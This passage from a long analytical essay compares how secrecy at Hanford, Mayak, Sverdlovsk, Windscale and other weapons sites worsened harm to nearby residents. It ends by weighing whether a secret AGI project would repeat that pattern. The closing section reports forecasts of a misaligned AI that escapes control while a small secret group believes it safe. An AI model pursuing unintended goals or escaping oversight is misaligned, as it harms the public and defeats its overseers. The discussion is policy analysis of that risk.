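$$b_{\text{observed}} = b_{\text{true}} \times \frac{V_{\text{dose}}}{V_{\text{dose}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

where $b$ is the rise in disease for each unit of dose, $V_{\text{dose}}$ is how much the true doses vary between people and $V_{\text{error}}$ is how much the mistakes vary. If the two vary equally, half of the effect disappears.

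Another kind of error, called Berkson error, leaves the slope about right. It occurs when researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average dose and the true doses scatter around that average. The investigators had assumed that all their errors were of this kind, and the panel thought that they had therefore overestimated the study's power, perhaps substantially.

Geography could also have hidden an effect. Thyroid disease was somewhat more common in the counties that received less iodine, perhaps for reasons unrelated to radiation, such as diet. This would make higher doses look protective, and most of the draft's estimates pointed slightly in that direction. The panel asked for an analysis that compared people within the same area.

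Dorn Steele suspects that the study missed a real effect because its dose estimates were too low. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer whom both sides in the lawsuit had accepted as an expert, wrote that the dose reconstruction had underestimated people's doses. The judge sealed his report in 1995.

By the panel's reasoning, if everyone's true dose was twice the estimate, Hanford's iodine should have caused more disease, and the study should have found it more easily. An underestimate would weaken the study only if its size varied from person to person. An overestimate is the more worrying possibility, because the study assumed that about twice as much iodine passed from cow to milk as other research had found. The true doses would then have caused fewer cancers, and the study would have had less chance of detecting them.

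When the study was published, a critic named Van Buren also objected, in HealthDay's *No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found*, that it had no unexposed group, only people with more exposure and people with less. The panel had already rejected this argument because a wide enough range of doses can reveal an effect without an unexposed group, and comparing participants with outsiders who had not had the same examinations would be misleading.

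In the *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (June 2002), Davis, Kopecky and colleagues included much of what the panel had requested. They analysed how dose uncertainty affected the study's power and repeated the dose comparisons with alternative estimates, using 100 possible doses for each person. They also tested whether the results depended on the northern counties with little iodine or on people who had lived elsewhere. Their main conclusion did not change.

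Dorn Steele says the study lacked the power to reach any conclusion, but the panel did not go that far. It thought the draft had ruled out a large effect but not a small one. It also thought the results were probably compatible with a Utah study that found more thyroid disease among children exposed to fallout from bomb tests. The panel's view is also a fair reading of the published study, which included almost the same people and only 19 cancers.

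We also learn little from the study about Native Americans who lived near Hanford. According to the National Academies, the team planned a similar study of nine tribes and nations but abandoned it because an increase in thyroid disease could not be detected among so few people. People with unusual diets may have received unusual doses, but even a heavily exposed group can be too small to study.

### The Urals cohorts

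Around Mayak, researchers did find an excess of cancer among people from the villages along the Techa River, whom they have followed since the Soviet period. Standring and colleagues describe an early comparison covering 1950 to 1982, in which cancer death rates were higher among riverside residents than among unexposed people in the same region. Rates also differed between Russians and the local Tatars and Bashkirs, whether or not they had been exposed, so a comparison group with a different ethnic mix could create a false difference or hide a real one.

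The evidence on leukaemia is stronger because the risk rose with dose. Researchers counted 50 deaths from leukaemia and attributed about 20 of them to radiation. Most of the extra cases appeared 5 to 20 years after the contamination began. Strontium-90 is a likely cause because it collects in bone, and leukaemia starts in the bone marrow.

The estimated risk was 0.85 extra cases for every 10,000 person-years per gray, with a 95 percent range of 0.2 to 1.5. If 10,000 people each received a gray (100 rad) to the marrow, that would mean about one extra case among them each year. Scaling the 20 deaths by the same range gives roughly 5 to 35, so the excess is probably real but its size is uncertain.

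Another Techa River study, *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, followed 9,908 women from 1956 to 2004 and found 131 cases. Their rate looked worse when compared with that of rural Russian women than with that of Russian women in general, so the result depended on the choice of comparison group. The Academies' panel had this problem in mind when it defended comparisons within the Hanford group.

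The Urals records are also less complete. Of the women who did not develop breast cancer, the researchers had lost track of 14 percent by the end of 2004, and they did not know the cause of death for 17 percent of those who had died. According to *Incidence and Mortality of Solid Cancers in People Exposed In Utero*, cancer registration began only in 1956, seven years after Mayak started dumping waste in the river, so the incidence figures omit earlier cancers. That later study extended the follow-up to 2009 for people whose mothers had lived by the Techa or worked at Mayak.

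The main study of the 1957 explosion, with 21,427 people, faces a harder problem, because few of them received high doses. The 1,100 people in the three nearest villages received an average of 57 rem to the bone marrow. If their leukaemia risk was the same as on the Techa, then over 40 years the explosion would have caused about

$$1{,}100 \times 0.57 \times 40 \times \frac{0.85}{10{,}000} \approx 2 \text{ extra cases}$$

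The people who left later had lower external doses, though they also ate contaminated food. Two extra cases of leukaemia would be almost impossible to detect among those that would occur anyway in a group of more than 20,000.

### How both results can be right

The Hanford study concerned the effect of iodine-131 on the thyroid, and Davis's team did not look for leukaemia. The leukaemia research on the Techa concerned bone marrow exposed to radiation, including from strontium-90. Iodine-131 gives the marrow very little dose and strontium-90 does little to the thyroid, so a rise in leukaemia on the Techa does not imply a rise in thyroid cancer at Hanford.

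The doses differed too. Half of the Hanford participants received less than about 10 rad to the thyroid. In Metlino the average was about 140 rem, though villages farther down the Techa received less. The Windscale study describes a similar contrast at Chernobyl, where tens of thousands of children received more than 100 rad to the thyroid and there is a clear excess of thyroid cancer. The excess is much less clear farther from the accident. The study also notes that a lack of iodine in the diet makes the thyroid more vulnerable, so the same dose can do more harm in one place than in another.

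Even if each rad carries the same risk, one study may find an effect that another misses. A rough test is to divide the number of extra cases by the square root of the number expected without the radiation, because chance makes a count vary by about that much. A result above 2 usually stands out from chance variation.

| Study | Expected anyway | Extra cases | Extra ÷ square root of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
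| Techa leukaemia | 30 | 20 | 3.7 |
| Hanford thyroid cancer, on the investigators' assumptions | 19 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Hanford thyroid cancer, with a third of that risk | 19 | 5 | 1.1 |

Under the investigators' assumptions, the Hanford study should have found an effect about as easily as the Techa research did. If the true risk was a third of what they assumed, Hanford's iodine could have given five of the participants cancer without the study detecting an effect. Errors in the dose estimates would make an effect even harder to detect.

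Other radiation studies disagree in much the same way. *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?*, a 2009 comparison, includes 12 studies of people who received moderate doses slowly, including two studies of people exposed along the Techa River. Among nuclear workers in 14 countries, cancer deaths rose by an estimated 60 percent per gray, but the uncertainty range included zero. Among Chernobyl clean-up workers, the estimate was 210 percent, and the range was well above zero. The two estimates could differ this much even if neither group of researchers made a mistake.

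### Twenty-five years in court

Beginning around 1990, thousands of people sued the companies that had run Hanford. Nineteen lawyers shared the cases. According to Archives West, they never filed a class action because the plaintiffs had too many different cancers and thyroid illnesses.

The companies did not dispute that iodine had escaped or that people had been exposed. According to another guide from Archives West, they argued that the government had been in charge of safety and that nobody could definitely link the iodine to a particular cancer. The court treated the figure of 740,000 curies as beyond dispute, but according to the guide, it came from years of negotiation and estimates based on incomplete records.

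The first judge, Alan McDonald, dismissed more than 2,000 plaintiffs in 1998, nearly half of the total. An appeals court reversed him, and many of those plaintiffs returned to the case. Then Tom Foulds, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, searched local land records and found that McDonald had been buying farmland near Hanford during the case. To get a federal loan, McDonald had certified that the land was free of radioactive contamination. He withdrew from the case in 2003, saying that he had done nothing wrong.

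His successor, William Nielsen, held trials for a few test plaintiffs. Each had to prove that Hanford had more likely than not caused the illness. Under this rule, a plaintiff can lose even when radiation has harmed many people with the same dose. On the thyroid study's original assumptions, the chance that Hanford had caused a cancer in someone with the average dose was

$$\frac{15}{34} \approx 44\%$$

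That falls short of the 50 percent the court required. If 34 people with that dose had sued, all of them should have lost by that standard, even though the iodine had made 15 of them ill. To pass 50 percent, a plaintiff would have needed a dose of more than about 23 rad, over twice the median in the study.

Juries found for two plaintiffs with thyroid cancer. Another plaintiff, Shannon Rhodes, lost after a mistrial. Deborah Clark, whose thyroid cancer had spread, asked for an early trial, but Nielsen refused in 2010 and she died the next year. The litigation ended in 2015 with modest settlements on undisclosed terms.

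The government had promised to cover its contractors' liability, so taxpayers paid about $100 million for the contractors' legal bills. The companies therefore had little financial reason to settle quickly. Dorn Steele thinks the arrangement was an important cause of the delay, though the dismissals, the appeals and the change of judge must also have added years.

### Compensation without a trial

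The Soviet government gave evacuees new houses but could not openly compensate anyone for an accident it denied until 1989. In 1993 Russia extended Chernobyl victims' benefits to people affected by the 1957 explosion and the dumping in the Techa, and in 1998 it passed a separate law for them.

The United States had its own scheme, the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. Applicants need only show that they have a listed disease and that they lived or worked in a listed place at the right time. They do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which avoids the problem of the 44 percent. The law expired in 2024, and Congress renewed and expanded it on 4 July 2025. By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 new claims and awarded more than $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026).

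The expansion left out people downwind of Hanford. The table follows the areas and payments in the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*.

| Group | Payment | Coverage around Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| People downwind of bomb tests | $100,000 | No part of Washington State |
| People present at bomb tests | $100,000 | None for living near Hanford |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | Washington's uranium mines and mills only |
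| Neighbours of Manhattan Project waste | $50,000, or medical costs if higher; $25,000 for survivors | None; only parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky |

Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, also lists Washington among the states whose contaminated weapons sites the law does not cover. The law does cover Missouri's waste sites, and Kimball attributes the Republican leaders' support for the program partly to their need for Missouri Senator Josh Hawley's vote on a much larger tax bill.

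As a result, someone who lived anywhere in Idaho for a year between January 1951 and November 1962 and later developed thyroid cancer can claim $100,000 for bomb-test fallout, but someone who grew up across the river from Hanford in the 1940s, drinking milk from the family cow, cannot claim anything for Hanford's iodine.

Former Hanford workers can seek compensation separately through Washington's state system, and in 2018 the state told officials to presume that work at the site had caused certain illnesses. But Giordano and Block (2026) report in *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* that the Energy Department has filed more than 500 appeals against such claims and spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and experts. The department did not recommend approving any of the 102 new claims since 2023.

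On 17 August 2026 James Moylan, who represents Guam in Congress, introduced a bill that would add areas around Hanford to the federal program. According to Ploughshares, it would also raise payments to $150,000 and extend the claims deadline from the end of 2027 to 2042. The *RECA FAQs* from Moylan's office lists thyroid disease among the illnesses the bill would add. That addition could matter more around Hanford than the higher payment, because an underactive thyroid is far more common than thyroid cancer. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still applying the 2025 rules.

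## What the three cases show about secrecy and safety

The United States and the Soviet Union had very different governments, but both hid releases from the people living nearby, and the American government kept its secret the longest.

| | Green Run, 1949 | Kyshtym, 1957 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or accidental | Deliberate | Accidental | Accidental |
| Pressure at the time | A new Soviet bomb program to monitor; fuel losing 8% of its iodine a day | The race to make plutonium | No known deadline, but a treaty banned the work |
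| Who knew within days | Hanford's staff and the Air Force | Mayak's managers and specialists, and the authorities who ordered evacuations | Probably Compound 19's commanders; health officials learned after nine days that it was anthrax |
| What officials told residents | Nothing | No reason for the evacuations; a newspaper called the glow the northern lights | That infected meat was to blame |
| Time to official admission | 36 years | Nearly 32 years | 13 years |
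| What led to the admission | Requests for records from a newspaper and campaign groups | No single known trigger; it followed Medvedev's research and Gorbachev's policy of openness | Journalists' questions, the Soviet collapse and Yeltsin's presidency |

The Green Run left nothing that residents could see, so American officials only had to keep quiet. The Soviet accidents were harder to ignore, since Kyshtym produced a visible glow in the sky and Sverdlovsk led to dozens of funerals, and in both cases people were given a false explanation.

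Secrecy could make a weapons plant more dangerous, or an accident there more harmful, in several ways. The three cases support some of these better than others.

### Deadlines and safety margins

Mayak is the best evidence that deadlines erode safety margins. When the plant could not clean its cooling water fast enough, managers cooled the tanks only intermittently instead of halting work until they fixed the problem.

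Hanford's early releases also fit, because operators dissolved fuel sooner when the army wanted plutonium sooner. But the heaviest releases came just after the war ended. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) describes a similar later choice that a Senate committee found in the records. In October 1948, an AEC advisory committee knew enough about Hanford's releases to worry about the workers' health but decided not to recommend closing the plant temporarily.

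Time pressure explains less about the Green Run. Healy may have accepted a poor forecast because the fuel was decaying, but he had about three days to spare, and no deadline required anyone to bypass the scrubbers. None of the accounts of the Sverdlovsk leak mentions a production target or a rush.

Deadlines also erode safety in programs that are not secret. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds until the International Space Station was due for completion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the screensaver taught staff to put the schedule first, whatever managers said about safety. But outsiders can see an open program's schedule and object to it. Hanford's neighbours could not do the same because they did not know there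 was a reason to.

### Self-regulation

All three plants regulated themselves, with visible consequences. The AEC could drop its own safety practices for a night because nobody outside the agency had the power to stop it. The ministry in charge of Mayak investigated the explosion there and blamed two of the plant's managers. In Sverdlovsk, the official who announced that meat was the source of the outbreak had once worked at Compound 19.

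This evidence is weaker than it looks because none of the plants had an outside regulator, so the cases cannot show how much difference one would have made. Hanford also greatly reduced its iodine emissions without one.

The lack of an independent body probably mattered more after the material escaped. Only the plants' own staff measured the radioactivity around Hanford and Mayak, so residents had nobody else to ask.

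### Compartmentalization and lost lessons

The managers of Hanford's waste tanks needed to know what had happened at Mayak. More than 20 years after the explosion, Energy Department officials still dismissed the idea that stored waste could explode. In 1990, the year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the department to identify Hanford tanks that might release waste because of rising temperature or pressure. The Soviet findings would have shown Hanford's engineers that the danger was real, though not exactly what to do about it, because Hanford's waste had a different composition.

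The CIA's vague reports could not have filled the gap, because only the Soviet Union knew the details.

Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on meat that people might have eaten at any time. This also hid how long inhaled spores can take to cause illness, which determines how long exposed people need antibiotics.

Compartmentalization inside the programs is harder to link to a particular injury. Healy overlooked milk even though he knew animals were eating the iodine, and military secrecy did not stop Abramovo's vets from alerting the hospitals.

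### Cover stories and medical care

Only Sverdlovsk clearly shows a cover story misdirecting medical care. Volunteers gave preventive antibiotics to victims' families and missed most of the people who had been downwind, though patients already in hospital received suitable drugs.

The Green Run had no cover story to mislead doctors. In 1957 the northern lights story probably affected nobody's treatment, but for lack of any explanation, farmers buried contaminated crops with their bare hands and villagers went on using closed land for hay. Silence can therefore harm people in the same way as a false story. But it also leaves them free to guess the truth, as some of Mayak's neighbours did when they avoided swimming in the lakes.

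### Rivals who knew

In May 1958 the CIA heard about an accident near Kyshtym, but it said nothing publicly for almost 20 years. Its silence fits the idea that a rival country with similar plants has its own reasons to stay silent, but no released document shows that this was the motive in 1958.

In the Sverdlovsk case, by contrast, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in March 1980, 11 months after the anthrax leak. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the accusation carried little risk of awkward questions at home. American officials also had much better evidence in 1980 than the vague rumours they had in 1958. Either difference could explain why they spoke up.

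Soviet officials denied the US accusation about Sverdlovsk for another 12 years, and many Western scientists distrusted it because it came from a rival and rested on secret evidence. There is no sign that the Soviet Union knew about the Green Run release at Hanford.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology safely for long. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents" and developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's condition led to severe damage within hours.

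Perrow blamed two properties of such systems. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event triggers the next too quickly for operators to understand what is happening. Backup equipment may not help, because it adds to the complexity and encourages people to take risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, managers relied on a second rubber seal in case the first failed in the cold, but both failed.

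Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others took a more hopeful view. They studied organizations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work for years with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the Understanding Society blog, lists what these researchers thought such organizations had in common. Their leaders put safety first, and the organizations had independent backups, trained constantly, and learned from accidents and near misses. They also gave authority to the people closest to a problem. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

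The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe, and that cover-ups and political manoeuvring had limited what anyone learned from its near misses. This is a serious problem for the high-reliability school, because an organization cannot learn from mistakes its members hide.

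Sagan's history does not settle the argument, though. As Leveson and colleagues point out, a long list of near misses could show either that the country was lucky or that its defences worked. They add that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, although Perrow's theory puts nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems.

Better management could have prevented all three releases, and none of them is a good example of a normal accident. The failures in Mayak's cooling system interacted in a way nobody had planned, but the staff probably had more than a year to fix them. The Sverdlovsk leak began with one missing filter, if Alibek's account is right. The Green Run was deliberate.

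Leveson and colleagues also separate reliability from safety. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning its neighbours, and wartime Hanford did much the same while making plutonium. Managers at a weapons plant regularly have to choose between safety and production, whereas air traffic control managers rarely face such a choice because their job is to keep aircraft apart.

They also doubt that the methods of air traffic controllers would work everywhere. The organizations in the high-reliability studies used stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. At Hanford and Mayak, engineers were running new processes on an industrial scale while scientists were still learning how the waste behaved and reached people.

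### The Moynihan commission

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the first broad study of American government secrecy that Congress had ordered in 40 years. In the *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan described secrecy as a kind of regulation that limits what citizens may know rather than what they may do. The government has to publish ordinary regulations, but citizens cannot find out how far the limits set by secrecy extend.

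The Moynihan Commission put the combined cost to government and industry of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion in 1995. It could not estimate the cost of the errors that secrecy allows. A task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz had warned in 1970 that classifying technical information could do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". Hanford's neglect of milk may be an example. If the plant had published its iodine measurements, a dairy scientist might have asked the question that Healy's colleagues missed.

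The commission also found that officials mixed secrecy that protected the country with secrecy that protected their own power. The AEC had done something similar when it gave its insurance branch a role in declassification.

The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* does not oppose secrecy as such. The commissioners thought that some of it saves lives, and that the government would guard its important secrets better if it had fewer of them. They proposed a law with these main rules:

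- Officials could classify information only if they could show a need to, and would have to weigh the public benefit of releasing it.
- Secrecy would lapse after 10 years unless the agency renewed it.
- After 30 years it would end unless release would cause demonstrable harm.
- Nobody could use the law to withhold information from Congress.

Under these time limits, the Green Run papers would have come up for release in 1959 and again in 1979, seven years before residents saw them. Release in either year would have helped people who wanted to understand an illness or bring a lawsuit, but it would have been too late to protect anyone from the iodine, which had almost all decayed by the spring of 1950. Residents needed a warning within hours, which a declassification schedule cannot provide.

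A law also doesn't guarantee openness. The commission noted that nuclear information was the one large area where American secrecy already rested on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Officials hid the Green Run under that act. Congress had still not passed the law the commission wanted twenty years after its report.

### Windscale, 1957

Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. Staff had been carrying out a Wigner release, a routine heating of the reactor's graphite to let out built-up energy. The fire released iodine-131, as the Green Run had, but this time the authorities quickly banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Batten (2011) adds that the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, paid farmers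 for the milk they threw away.

The milk ban after the Windscale fire shows that a secret weapons program can warn its neighbours. It also suggests that ACHRE was right to think specialists understood the danger of contaminated milk before the fire, whereas Healy believed they learned of it from the fire.

The government was less open about the cause. Sir William Penney, who led Britain's bomb designers, chaired an inquiry that interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. According to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*, the inquiry began on 17 October and reported on 26 October. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament on 8 November that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he published only a "less technical version". Britain kept Penney's own report secret until January 1988, about 30 years in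 all, which is nearly as long as the Soviet Union denied the Mayak explosion.

Macmillan's reasons had little to do with protecting weapons. *Windscale accident papers released* (Taylor, 1988) reported that he had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. The official historian Lorna Arnold, interviewed in *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), found Macmillan's copy with red notes on every page. She said he feared Washington's reaction because he was about to restore Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States.

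The published version criticised some of the staff. Arnold thought this unfair and blamed a range of deficiencies at the plant that had made the fire "an accident waiting to happen". While she was writing her history, a well-known man pressed her to remove her defence of the workers. Even with access to the secret papers, she could not establish exactly what started the fire, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The official inquiry at Mayak had also blamed people at the plant.

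Self-regulation was a problem here too. When an MP asked for an independent inquiry, Macmillan answered that nearly all the experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority. But he asked a separate Medical Research Council committee to comment on the health measures, so the public got more outside review of the accident than anyone near Hanford or Mayak had received.

Nothing suggests that the milk ban after the Windscale fire caused a panic, though officials often justify secrecy by saying that the truth would cause one. Windscale's manager, Gethin Davey, had talked to local meetings about the plant for years, and after the fire he and his senior staff explained it to miners and farmers. The plant's doctor, who was not a neutral witness, told Arnold that people were calmer the farther they lived from London. Batten writes that farmers and the public were worried despite reassuring press reports.

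### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction. Fallout landed on inhabited islands, which American forces evacuated two to three days later. On 11 March the AEC announced that 264 islanders and Americans had received some radiation in a "routine" test and that all were well. The AEC had already begun a classified medical study of the islanders, many of whom developed burns and lost their hair.

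The AEC did not know that a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, had also been under the cloud. When the boat reached port on 14 March, its 23 crew members had radiation sickness. A Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. The chief radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Once the boat had docked in Japan, the Americans could not control what doctors and reporters found out. The AEC refused to say what the fallout contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked. The refusal deprived the doctors of information, but it did not keep the secret for long, because Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves. Hanford and Mayak harmed people inside their own countries, where officials controlled the measurements, and those secrets lasted for decades.

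### The naval reactors

The US Navy has run secret reactors since the 1950s and reports that none has had an accident that harmed people or the environment. This is the best evidence that a program can keep its designs secret and still be safe.

Several features of the program may explain its record. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years, his office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and his staff at the shipyards reported directly to him. The program kept its designs from the public but submitted them to the AEC's committee of reactor safety experts. It also settled early on water-cooled reactors, after Rickover tried one cooled by liquid sodium in a single submarine and replaced it. Keeping to one basic type gave his engineers the stable, familiar technology that the high-reliability researchers saw in their best examples.

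The crews also live a few metres from their reactors, so a navy that neglects reactor safety endangers its own sailors and ships. By contrast, the people most at risk from the iodine Hanford released had no say in running the plant.

But much of the evidence for this record comes from the Navy itself. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. The Navy did learn from the disaster in secret. It introduced much stricter safety checks, but did not release most of the inquiry's records until a court ordered it to in 2020.

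### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five specialists. The defence ministry said that a rocket engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation on its website, then deleted the notice. Two days after the explosion, the state nuclear company admitted that an "isotope power source" had been involved. American officials think the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

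Doctors in Arkhangelsk later told reporters that nobody had warned them some of the injured were contaminated. As in Sverdlovsk, military secrecy kept hospital staff from learning what their patients had been exposed to, and this time it also put the staff at risk.

Russia admitted within days that radioactive material was involved, whereas the admission about Kyshtym took nearly 32 years. Local radiation monitors and the internet made complete denial difficult. Seven years later, however, Russia still has not said what the device was.

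### What the comparison leaves out

The three main cases are well known because they went wrong and the truth came out. Leveson and colleagues criticise the high-reliability researchers for choosing organizations with good safety records and assuming that their habits explained the success. Choosing only failures creates the opposite problem. All three programs were secret, but we can't tell from them whether secret programs have more accidents than open ones. To find out, someone would need to compare accidents per year of operation at secret and open plants that do similar work.

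Nobody can make that count, because some accidents may still be hidden. If $n$ accidents have become public and a fraction $f$ of all accidents ever do, the true number is

$$N = \frac{n}{f}$$

Nobody knows what fraction of accidents in secret programs become public. Three known accidents would mean six in total if half become public, and 30 if only a tenth do. The average delay in the three cases was 27 years, which is probably too low because it leaves out accidents that are still secret. An accident in 1995 that stayed hidden as long as the Green Run would not become public until 2031.

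Mayak may provide a recent example. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a fission product, at levels too low to harm people far from the source. Many researchers suspect a release from Mayak, but Russia denies that there was an accident.

Companies in open, regulated industries hide accidents too. In 2007 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that a reactor at its Fukushima plant had probably undergone an accidental chain reaction for several hours in 1978. The company had kept the event secret for 29 years, even though the plant was a civilian power station overseen by a government regulator.

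## Would a secret AGI project repeat the pattern?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (*The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked his predictions in May 2026 and found that the leading AI companies had not merged and that Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he expected.

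A company could also run a secret AGI project by building AGI, using it only in-house and telling only a few officials. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. METR, another testing organisation, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before its public release is therefore not enough.

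### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set out his argument in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies were announcing new capabilities three to nine months after first achieving them, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer. He thinks this would become dangerous in four steps:

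1. The company's leaders hide AGI because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop.
2. They tell the White House, partly to get help with security. If an employee later raises the alarm, the president is already involved and sees a traitor.
3. Officials avoid consulting many outside experts, because each one might leak.
4. A few dozen people end up judging whether the AI is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which warnings to act on.

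Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that is more capable than people and misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), while the group in charge believes it is safe. He was no more optimistic in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in which he considered loss of control more likely than not if the present race continues.

His remedy is to let far more people check the work. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model they were still using internally, and would publish their reasons for thinking it safe. A simple model shows why numbers could matter. If $n$ people each have a chance $q$ of noticing a flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

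$$(1-q)^n$$

If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing the flaw, a group of 30 would miss it 74 percent of the time, and a group of 300 would miss it only 5 percent of the time.

But people in one closed group do not work independently. They share training, data and an interest in the project's success, so they tend to miss the same things. At Hanford, Parker's whole department studied iodine in farm animals and overlooked milk. More biologists with the same training might not have helped much.

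METR's recent attempt to assess the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies provides some evidence that secrecy hampers checking. A METR researcher described the work in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence, July 2026). The team had to justify each question in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could see everything, and during one exercise a single employee had to keep his findings from his manager for three weeks.

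Once METR could discuss the material with more specialists, the specialists raised many points that the small group had not considered. The researcher does not say whether any of these changed METR's conclusions, and METR has an interest in getting more access. But the companies involved had agreed to cooperate, and a secret state project would probably allow less access.

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a project. Only a company's developers, leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies know what its new model can do. The spies steal the model, which intensifies the race. Managers then dismiss worries about the model's successor because their methods "seem to work well enough in practice", and expect doubters to prove otherwise. A scenario is not evidence, but Energy Department officials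 dismissed the danger of exploding waste tanks in much the same way in 1978.

### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's main worry is theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to build it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of his essay, he warned that China could use a stolen model to automate its own AI research and wipe out the American lead. A thief could also ignore all of the developers' safety measures.

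He thought it even more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets, the methods developers use to build better models. He estimated that these could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, yet a researcher could give one away in a short conversation. To protect both, he proposed isolating data centres from outside networks, moving researchers into secure buildings, limiting what each person knows, monitoring staff constantly and restricting their freedom to leave. A security expert had estimated that China could probably steal the weights from even a well-protected company if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

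*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) also examines how to secure a national project, from its buildings to its chip supply. Harris and Harris redacted parts of the report before publishing it.

Aschenbrenner's best historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe concluded from a mistaken measurement that graphite would not work. The Germans could not check his result against Fermi's, so they pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project.

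Secrecy can also prevent people from correcting mistakes that endanger the public. Hanford's managers could not check their assumptions about waste tanks against what Soviet engineers had learned at Mayak. Fermi's silence helped because it left a mistake uncorrected in an enemy's weapons program. But a mistake about how to control AGI could harm everyone, whichever country made it.

Aschenbrenner believes that secrecy would make AGI safer by protecting the United States' lead. The country could stop for six months to work on preventing misalignment if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead.

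Tight security would itself use up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner gives a slowdown of 10 percent as an example. At that pace, two years of research would take

$$\frac{24}{0.9} \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

It is reasonable to accept a three-month delay to protect a lead of a year or more. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that protection against foreign states would slow research a lot, including safety research. At two-thirds of normal speed, 24 months of research would take 36, which would erase a one-year lead.

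He would not hide the project from everyone. In a footnote to *The Project*, he notes that neither Congress nor the vice-president knew about the Manhattan Project, and says the country should probably not repeat that. He would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. This would be better oversight than Hanford had during the war, but a congressional committee already oversaw the AEC in 1949, and the Green Run still went ahead.

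Rules inside a closed project could replace some of the missing outside scrutiny. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal ways to dissent, whistleblower protections, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start. The Navy's record with reactors suggests that a secret program can run safely with strong internal rules. But the right to stop work helps only if staff recognise the danger. Healy said that he could have postponed the Green Run and chose not to.

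### Would a lead buy time for safety?

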